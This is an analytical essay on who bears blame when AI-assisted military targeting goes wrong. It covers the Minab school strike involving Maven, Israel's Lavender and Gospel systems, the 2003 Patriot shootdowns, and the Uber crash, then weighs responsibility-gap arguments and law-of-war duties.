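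By the autumn, people involved in the internal review had given Bloomberg a different account, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Maven had cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

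Both accounts trace the error to a wrong record that people had failed to correct, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Bloomberg adds that the error then passed through a system whose users trusted it too much. One person can be to blame for the record and another for the excessive trust, but neither finding means that the software is to blame.

Bloomberg's account and CNN's are harder to reconcile. Staff who trust a machine too much accept what it displays, whereas commanders who bypass its warnings overrule part of it. Both could have happened, with different people or even the same ones, who might have welcomed a quick list but disliked its alerts. But the two explanations call for different remedies, since training people to be more sceptical of software would do little about an officer who already ignores its warnings.

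The strike might also have happened without Maven. The building had stayed listed for years, through several human reviews, so a slower planning process could well have sent the same coordinates to the same ship. But Maven plausibly reduced the work that went into each target. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. A staff that had to build such lists by hand would have attacked fewer sites or begun later, and might have used some of the extra time to look at recent pictures of Minab. This is a guess, but it is a better reason to think the software mattered than the fact that the school appeared in its output.

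Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. These statements are difficult to reconcile, but they can both be true if "select" means making the formal decision. In October, the retired general David Petraeus similarly said he believed that AI had helped with targeting and that a person had made the decision.

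Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In Minab, the approving officers evidently had the authority to refuse, but nobody has shown publicly that they had the time or information to use it well.

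Accounts of what the language model Claude did differ even more. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. The Decoder says Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a much smaller role, scanning and summarising relevant documents, and writes that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions.

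Some of this disagreement may be about words. If Claude read intelligence reports and pulled out the sites they mentioned, one reporter could call that summarising and another target identification. The 1,000 figure is harder to reconcile with Albergotti's account, unless somebody credited Claude with Maven's whole output. None of these accounts mentions Claude handling the record for the school, and its part in the Minab strike, if any, is unknown.

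| Party | Reported contribution | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Built software that produced target lists in minutes; after the strike they helped add checks for anomalies and signs of civilian use | The changes suggest that earlier checks were weak, but nobody has published what Maven could do in February |
| Integrators | Left the 2019 note in a tool with no link to the target database | Several news investigations agree; no official finding is public |
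| Operators | One analyst noticed the school; later reviewers kept the site listed; some staff trusted Maven too much | The first two points are widely reported; the third depends on Bloomberg's sources |
| Commanders | Approved the strike, reportedly after bypassing warnings about old intelligence | The bypass depends on Cohen's unnamed sources, and the names of those who approved are not public |

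### An investigation without a published report

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Commanders had not ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

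The sources attributed this to damage control. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. A US official instead told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators should have no connection with agencies involved in the strike. The Pentagon had commissioned that investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command.

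The official's argument has some force, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own failure. But the same argument applies to Central Command, whose officers had created the coordinates. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April, and it kept them. The official said the delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned in interviews, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and might have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

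US officials have made only partial public admissions. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the Minab attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", and in July he doubted that a report could be conclusive. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had carried out the strike and that it amounted to a war crime. The mission also said the US had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, according to Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The mission had asked to meet American officials but received no response. Lawyers, including Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, have since examined US responsibility in more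 detail.

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had not announced a release date as of 23 October.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Minab error began with one wrong record. The central allegation about Gaza is that the Israeli military knew roughly how often its software was wrong and used it anyway.

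The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Yuval Abraham described it in *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, had said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. The military has said that the Gospel gives recommendations to human analysts, and that the aim is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match is a weak measure of quality, because analysts who accepted every recommendation would also produce one.

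Lavender, by contrast, rates people. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave general approval for using its lists.

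A 10% error rate among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The check behind that rate tested whether people had a link to Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. The rate also applied to only one threshold, and the officers said that the number of names depended on where staff set the threshold. Sample size is probably not a serious problem, since even 300 names would be enough to estimate the rate to within three or four percentage points.

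One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and had no "added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking only a target's sex would catch women the software had marked by mistake, but would miss nearly every wrongly marked man.

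On this account, the designers contributed to the errors through the training data as well as the threshold. One source said that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers among its examples. Software trained this way could mark people whose lives resembled a rescue worker's. These designers belonged to the military, so no outside company separated them from the users. As the integrator, the army linked the lists to tracking programs that reported when a marked man had entered his home, which helps explain why families died with the targets.

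According to the officers, commanders pressed for more targets and decided how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. In the first weeks of the war, they allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. If their account is right, the most serious value judgment was a policy set by people, which would have been just as questionable if the target list had been perfectly accurate.

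The Israeli military rejects most of this. In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

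"Database" and "scoring system" could describe the same software, but the denial that it makes predictions directly contradicts the officers. An Israeli officer's earlier remarks make that denial hard to accept in full. In *IDF colonel discusses "data science magic powder" for locating terrorists* (2024), Harry Davies and Bethan McKernan report on a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known members of a group and applies a threshold, and he said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also insisted that people make the decisions. The talk shows that the military had software of this general kind, but it does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 10% or the 20 seconds, for which Abraham's sources are still the main evidence.

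### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is a weapon rather than a decision-support system, and in 2003 it sorted radar tracks by fixed rules instead of machine learning. But a crew deciding whether to fire on something the software has labelled a missile is in much the same position as an analyst with a recommendation, and has less time.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the pilot's instruments warned of a threat from the ground.

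The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. As the aircraft descended towards its base, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this label were very broad because the designers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat Iraq actually posed.

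The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had completed its training, but the training had focused on generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms. If they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was heading for them, and waiting would have been the wrong decision if the system's label had been correct.

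Two other safeguards had failed. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio query. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the query modes. The battery was also working largely on its own because its communications equipment was still in transit from the US. With better links to other units, the battery's crew might have learned that a friendly aircraft was approaching. The people responsible for these faults were those who maintained the aircraft's equipment, supplied the battery and sent it into operation without all its communications links.

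The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, a problem that training exercises had already exposed but nobody had fixed. It also found that the air-defence network gave crews too little information about what else was in the sky. Finally, it criticised the way Patriot operated. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq in 2003.

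The board's figures show how badly it suited Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. If the software had mislabelled just one sortie in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The same arithmetic applies to the classifier that screened a district with few lawful targets.

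Commanders contributed by deciding how crews could use the system. The British board criticised the rules of engagement for doing too little to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft that the software had classified as a missile. Commanders had a more direct part in the Navy shootdown, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to a ready state. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers could fire once they were ready, and nobody gave a separate order to shoot.

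Little about the Tornado case is in dispute compared with Minab and Gaza. The main disagreement is over whether to emphasise the crew's failure to question the label or the army's training of them for speed and trust. Both official reports lean towards the second view, and the evidence favours it, since the crew behaved as their instructors intended.

### Who was held to account?

In the Patriot cases, institutions explained what had gone wrong, but no public record shows that anyone faced a court martial. The British board's job was to establish causes rather than to apportion blame. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, and it did not name individuals. The families received an explanation, which is part of accountability, but the people who had set the broad criteria or left the identification problem unfixed faced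 no known consequences.

There has been no comparable explanation for Lavender or the Gospel. No Israeli officer, analyst or engineer is publicly known to have been punished over a recommendation from either system. An inquiry into such a recommendation is unlikely because the military denies that Lavender makes the predictions at issue. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, but the court's public summary of the charges does not mention targeting software.

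Published accounts of the Minab strike name nobody whom the Pentagon has disciplined. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, although the system still cannot correct the official target database by itself. The U.S. Senate letter set a 20 July deadline for the Pentagon to hand over the complete investigation. Kaine then asked the Pentagon to explain by 14 August why the school had stayed on the target list and who still had to sign off on the report. In October, Representative Jason Crow was still asking for the investigation's status and release date.

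## Can it turn out that nobody is to blame?

Nobody is known to have been punished in the Patriot, Gaza and Minab cases, and this may have ordinary explanations, such as an army's reluctance to punish its own people. Some philosophers go further and argue that, with certain machines, even honest investigators who knew every fact would find nobody they could fairly blame. If they are right, better investigations will not solve the problem, and the only remedy may be to stop using the machines.

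### The argument for a responsibility gap

The computer scientist Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from two familiar conditions for blame. People must know the relevant facts about their actions and be able to choose freely among real alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use these conditions to decide whom to blame. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, usually in a manual, and so hands control of it to the user. People who burn down their houses with a candle are to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

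Machines that learn while in use disrupt this handover. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic by trial and error, and strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them, and the people who run the building did not choose it. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns this way will sometimes try things that fail. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that they will cause harm for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

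Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

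1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible if they warned buyers about the weapon's limits, or if it acted in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose the target itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because blame only makes sense for something we could punish, and punishment requires an ability to suffer.
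5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The word "typically" matters because Sparrow accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that routinely cause such deaths.

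The premise about the commander is the hardest to assess. If "autonomous" only meant "hard to predict", the commander would be like an officer who fires long-range artillery and accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow agrees that this officer is responsible. His argument therefore depends on the machine choosing in some richer sense, and he concedes that the nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious". He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions that the adults sending them into battle don't control, but understand too little to be blamed. In 2007 he thought that existing weapons were still like artillery. So even if the argument is sound, it applies only to machines that make real choices but can't be blamed for them, and it is unclear how anyone would recognise such a machine.

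Matthias's version requires only unpredictability, so it is easier to apply to present software but also easier to rebut. He considers the reply that manufacturers can know how often their machines fail, and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. This rejection seems hasty. A drunk driver can't predict whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but is still to blame if they kill someone. Similarly, officers who know that a tenth of the names on a list are wrong, as Israeli intelligence officers said of Lavender, may not know which names are wrong, but they know enough to be reckless if they take no further precautions.

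### When a person makes the final decision

Sparrow's aircraft acts alone, whereas decision-support systems leave the formal decision to a person. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, think this difference is decisive, because the humans who program or activate semi-autonomous machines remain responsible. If they are right, the gap is a problem for a kind of weapon that few armies use. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) says that the usual approach to military AI is to team people with machines, but warns that responsibility can be misplaced.

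Sparrow is less confident that human approval is enough. He thinks approval avoids the problem for a while, but that a version of the problem returns when people rely crucially on a machine's judgement. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns sensor data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but has no time to check the icons. Sparrow asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if an icon was wrong, and leaves the question open.

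The pilot in this example meets one condition for blame, control, because nothing prevents a decision not to fire. But the pilot may not meet the other condition, knowledge. Similarly, the officer in the launcher example who sees "strike now" at the top of the list is free to choose, but might be badly misinformed about what the choice involves. Sparrow's argument about machines that choose their own targets therefore doesn't apply to advisory systems. The worry about advisory systems is that people rely on information they can't check.

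How far ignorance excuses an officer depends on what the officer could have found out. Suppose the database lists an apartment block as empty when it is full. An officer with 40 minutes and a drone overhead would be negligent not to look, but one with a minute, no other sensor and no reason to doubt the record would be hard to blame. Many officers are probably somewhere in between. They can't check a particular recommendation, but they have some idea of how often the system is wrong and in what circumstances. They can insist on a second source before a strike in a city, or refuse to use the system there at all.

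People can only be expected to check so much. Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since the software is needed because there are too few experts. Similarly, a small targeting cell that relies on software to do the work of a much larger one cannot also redo that work by hand. An operator who approves a bad recommendation under these conditions may have done nothing wrong. The people who set the pace and staffing levels are better candidates for blame.

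The Tornado shootdown followed this pattern. Even if we excuse the Patriot crew entirely, their excuses arose from the faults of the designers who set such broad criteria for identifying a missile and the officials who left a known identification problem unfixed.

A true responsibility gap would require everyone to have behaved well. Imagine that the designers tested the software thoroughly and disclosed its error rate, the commander used it only where that rate was tolerable, and the operator made every check there was time for. The software still mislabels one building, and a family dies. Nobody is to blame, but it is not obvious that anybody should be. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. We call this an accident and share the cost. The family's death is far worse, and the state may owe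 the relatives an explanation and compensation, but it too seems to be an accident. In Sparrow's example, blame seems due because an autonomous weapon decided to kill men who were surrendering. The kind of gap he describes is therefore probably rare with systems that only give advice.

### Can commanders take the blame?

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that there is no gap even with fully autonomous weapons, because commanders already answer for agents whose moral judgement they have reason to doubt. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green responsible for the murders, but also blames the leaders who kept him on duty despite overwhelming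 evidence that he could not be trusted to tell civilians from combatants.

Schieman thinks commanders have a similar duty towards machines that are capable but morally obtuse. He describes Captor, a US Navy mine from the 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. The mine could do little more than match a sound, so the Navy had to limit the danger to other ships by choosing where and when to lay it. In the same way, a commander could allow a targeting system to rank strikes in open desert but not in a town.

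This is persuasive when there are warning signs or known limits, but less so when a system gives few signs of what it lacks, as a highly capable one may. Schieman grants that the burden on commanders will grow and may seem unfair to them, but replies "so much the worse for fairness". He has a point about duties, since an officer who doesn't understand a system can decline to use it. But an officer who investigated it properly and was still surprised has fulfilled that duty, and it is hard to see what they would then be blamed for.

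Champagne and Tonkens try to make the burden fair by asking for consent. A person of high rank, such as a president or a general, would agree in advance to take the blame and the praise for anything the machines did. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to that of a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's actions even without having caused them. They admit that it resembles scapegoating, but argue that free and informed consent removes the injustice. The arrangement should also make leaders more careful, because a general who is unwilling to sign has a good reason not to deploy the machines.

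Consent can make someone liable to a penalty, but it is more doubtful that it can make them blameworthy. An insurer that agrees to pay for fire damage is not to blame for the fire. Similarly, giving relatives the name of a person who volunteered to be punished does not tell them who wronged them. Scale is also a problem, because a system like Maven may contribute to thousands of strikes in a single campaign, and one general can only resign or go to prison once, however many of those strikes go wrong.

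Champagne and Tonkens's idea may also be stronger than they claim. They describe the link between the signatory and the harm as non-causal, but a general who authorises a system knowing that it will make mistakes has helped to cause those mistakes. The general can make that decision carefully or carelessly, and so can deserve blame for it in the ordinary way. The signature would then be useful mainly as evidence of who made the decision and what they knew.

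Under a later proposal, the "moral gambit", more people would accept responsibility. Everyone who knowingly designs, develops or deploys an unpredictable system would take moral responsibility for what it does, including harm that nobody could foresee. They would have to do this voluntarily, not as a condition of their rank, and regard any later blame as a judgement on their own character. In return, they would be entitled to full information about the system and its risks. But the proposal excludes lethal weapons, on the grounds that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. By the same reasoning, it would also exclude an unpredictable system that recommends whom to kill.

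Even where the gambit is allowed, its effect would depend on the institution. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If armies treat lost gambits like this, accepting responsibility carries little risk. Strict enforcement could cause the opposite problem. An officer who expects blame for a bad strike, but none for refusing to use a system that would have spared civilians, has a reason to refuse every time. Drug regulators face a similar incentive, because the public notices deaths from a drug approved too soon more readily than deaths caused by delaying one. Both objections also apply to the blank cheque. The record after Minab suggests that, for now, too much leniency is the greater danger.

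### Might a gap be welcome?

The replies above all treat a gap as something to close, but the philosopher John Danaher has argued that some gaps are welcome because some choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important. The person who makes such a choice may feel heavy guilt even after choosing as well as anyone could, and letting a machine decide might spare them some of it.

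The burden is real but hard to measure. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder. Devitt also discusses *moral injury*, the psychological harm soldiers suffer when they feel they have done or taken part in something that violates their deepest convictions. Devitt adds that most drone pilots suffer neither.

Danaher's argument fits advisory systems poorly. In the launcher example, the commander still has to choose between the residents and the people within the launcher's range, whichever option the system ranks first. The ranking relieves the commander of that choice only if the commander accepts the recommendation without thinking, which is the habit that human approval is supposed to prevent. Some of the relief would also come from not having to give reasons to the residents' relatives, and on Sparrow's view someone owes them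 those reasons. A better way to help the commander might be an inquiry that requires a full explanation of the decision but makes clear that, in a true dilemma, nobody deserves blame for the loss itself.

### Many hands

Blame can also disappear in a much more ordinary way, which Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described in 1996 as the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no one whose contribution was serious enough to justify blaming them for all of it. Her account, which Devitt summarises, includes three other barriers to accountability for computer systems: people excuse bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

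The problem can arise without machines that learn, and even when everyone involved is at fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong record reaches a strike list only if five people in turn miss it. If they are careful, each misses one error in five, and 1 wrong record in 3,125 gets through. If they are all a little careless and each misses half, 1 in 32 gets through. Together, their carelessness makes a wrongful strike almost 100 times as likely, but each person's carelessness only multiplies the risk by 2.5. Each can also truthfully say that any of the other four could have stopped it.

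The calculation assumes that the five people make their mistakes independently. In Minab, several reviewers may have looked at the same old pictures. If so, additional reviews would have added much less protection than calculated.

We can still blame each of the five for being careless. But we can't easily blame any one of them for the deaths, and five mild reprimands seem a poor response to a school full of dead children. This is the most plausible form of responsibility gap for decision-support systems. It arises because the faults are small and spread across several people, and it would exist even if the software were completely predictable.

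It may help to look for people who could see the whole chain. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) treats every person, decision and technology on the way to a use of force as a point where accountability can apply or fail. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from a deliberate or negligent choice by institutions, rather than from the technology. "Any" is probably too strong, since an institution can take every reasonable precaution and still be unlucky. But the claim fits Minab well. The faults in the target database were no secret, and somebody had the authority to fix them. A person who leaves a known weakness in a system that five others depend on has done something worse than miss one error. (How to divide responsibility along the chain is a separate question.)

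### The nearest human takes the blame

When many people contribute to an accident, the public sometimes blames whoever was closest to it, rather than no one. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her metaphor, a human operator with little real control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

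The best-known example is from civilian life. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Devitt describes how the software repeatedly reclassified her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, then as "other" at 1.5 seconds. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to react. The test driver, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone and took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

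Uber had made such a failure more likely. It had turned down the car's safety settings because it considered them oversensitive and distracting for drivers. In 2017 it also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. This left nobody to help monitor the car or notice when the driver's attention lapsed, just as the software was improving and long drives were becoming more monotonous. Arizona let companies set their own safety policies.

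Accounts of the legal outcome are often wrong. Devitt, for example, writes that a judge found the driver solely liable, but the case never went to trial. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. This outcome was much milder than a finding of sole liability, although the driver was still the only person criminally charged.

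The driver deserved some of the blame. Devitt accepts that a driver who had been watching the road could have seen Herzberg and prevented the crash. But people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely needs them, which has been known since British radar operators in the Second World War began to miss signals late in their watches. This helps explain why a driver's mind might wander, but it is a weaker excuse for looking at a phone. It also makes Uber's decision to put only one person in the car look worse, because the company could have foreseen that the driver's attention would fail. The managers also deserved some blame, but they never had to answer for their decisions in a criminal court.

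Devitt fears that armies will treat their operators in the same way. Armies often explain the deaths of civilians by pointing to "bad apples", soldiers who kill on purpose, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good soldiers whose institutions put them in situations where they cannot judge well, and who then suffer unfair blame or moral injury. These soldiers may have too little time or information to do anything except comply. If a recommendation conflicts with an expert's own judgement, the expert must either follow the recommendation without knowing the reasons for it or reject it and risk a worse result.

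Devitt expects language models to make this harder. They give reasons in fluent prose, and an operator may mistake a simplified or incomplete argument for a good one. Devitt also criticises a 2023 demonstration of a military language-model product from Palantir. The company promised a secure record of what operators and the AI did, but its public materials did not explain how an operator could check the model's information. A record of this kind would show that the operator approved a strike, but not whether they had any means of knowing better. Investigators who relied on it could easily blame the wrong person. (Devitt also proposes practical tools for spotting such conditions in advance.)

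The explanation of how operators get into this position is convincing, and the Patriot crew fits it closely. The prediction that they will be the ones punished has less support so far. In the three military cases, secrecy and institutional loyalty seem to have protected operators along with everyone else. That could change if an army under public pressure needed someone to blame and had a log naming an operator. Operators can also suffer moral injury without being punished, as might happen to an analyst who approved names in 20 seconds each and later learned who some of those people were.

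## What do the law and military rules demand of each party?

Before convicting anyone over a bad strike, a court asks whether that person had a legal duty, broke it, and had the state of mind the offence requires. The law of war puts most of its duties on the people who plan and order attacks and very few on the people who build software. The state is responsible for its armed forces as a whole. Armed forces also have internal rules, some of which apply to designers.

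### Which treaties bind which states

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind every state. The detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) operates under the Rome Statute of 1998. Several states involved in recent cases never joined these two later treaties.

| State | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, never ratified | Signed, then told the UN it would not join |
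| Israel | Never signed | Signed, then told the UN it would not join |
| Iran | Signed, never ratified | Signed, never ratified |
| Palestine | Party since 2014 | Party since 2015 |
| United Kingdom | Party since 1998 | Party since 2001 |

Whether a state has joined a treaty matters less for the rules it must follow than for which courts can try a case. Customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding, applies even to states outside a treaty. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the US accepts the duty to take precautions in attack as customary law. But customary law does not give a court jurisdiction. The ICC has claimed jurisdiction over Israelis for crimes in Gaza because Palestine joined the Rome Statute. It could not try anyone over the attack in Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction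 or the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto, referred the case.

### Duties before and during an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That plainly includes the commander, and probably the operator who validates a target. An analyst who only labels images is a harder case. For the launcher beside the apartment block, the main duties are roughly these:

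- **Verification.** Planners must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. Somebody should look at a recent picture of the launcher and the block.
- **Choice of weapon and method.** They must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Waiting 40 minutes for the residents to leave is therefore a legal question as well as a moral one.
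- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Cancellation.** They must call off or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.
- **Warning.** They must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it.

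None of the software's three options included a warning, so a commander who considered only those options could overlook a legal duty.

How much the law demands depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it took the word to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An officer with a minute to decide therefore has to do less than one with a week. Kumar quotes commentators who point out that a measure beyond a junior commander's authority may be feasible for a very senior one, so the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command.

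No treaty says how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher can justify, so the proportionality rule cannot supply the weight *w* that a scoring program needs, although it would forbid some values. The test also concerns what planners expected beforehand, not what happened. If the database lists the block as empty, the expected harm is close to zero and the attack looks proportionate. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, rightly adds that one must ask whether the estimate came from adequate precautions.

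Natali Gbele, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), argues that the duty to verify covers the software as well as the target, so commanders must assess how reliable the system is. Gbele relies partly on a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for that country. It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Extending that requirement to AI is not settled law, but it seems a modest step. An officer who acted on an informant's tips without asking how often the informant was right would also be failing to verify. Few commanders could audit a machine-learning model, so in practice the duty would probably mean asking how often the system errs in similar conditions and how old its data are.

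### When a mistake becomes a crime

Officers can break these rules without committing a crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and its general rule requires both intent and knowledge. An officer who mistakes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack a school. The war crime of disproportionate attack also requires knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive. Most honest mistakes, including careless ones, therefore fall outside international criminal law.

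Lawyers disagree about whether someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", the term Additional Protocol I uses. Kumar cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment in the *Galić* case, which held that such a person does. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town at high and unjustifiable risk to civilians without wanting to kill them. American military law usually takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, which would exclude that person.

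The disagreement matters most when people approve a system's output knowing its error rate, as the Israeli officers said happened with Lavender. That fits recklessness fairly well. An ICC prosecutor might go further and argue intent, because the Rome Statute also treats people as intending a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. With thousands of names, some wrongful deaths were close to certain. The defence would reply that nobody intended to attack any particular civilian. Courts have not had to choose between these arguments, because by 2025 nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system, according to *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

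*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes, the commander knew or should have known about them, and the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute reserves a more lenient standard, which requires knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, for civilian superiors, though Just Security describes that standard as the test for command responsibility.

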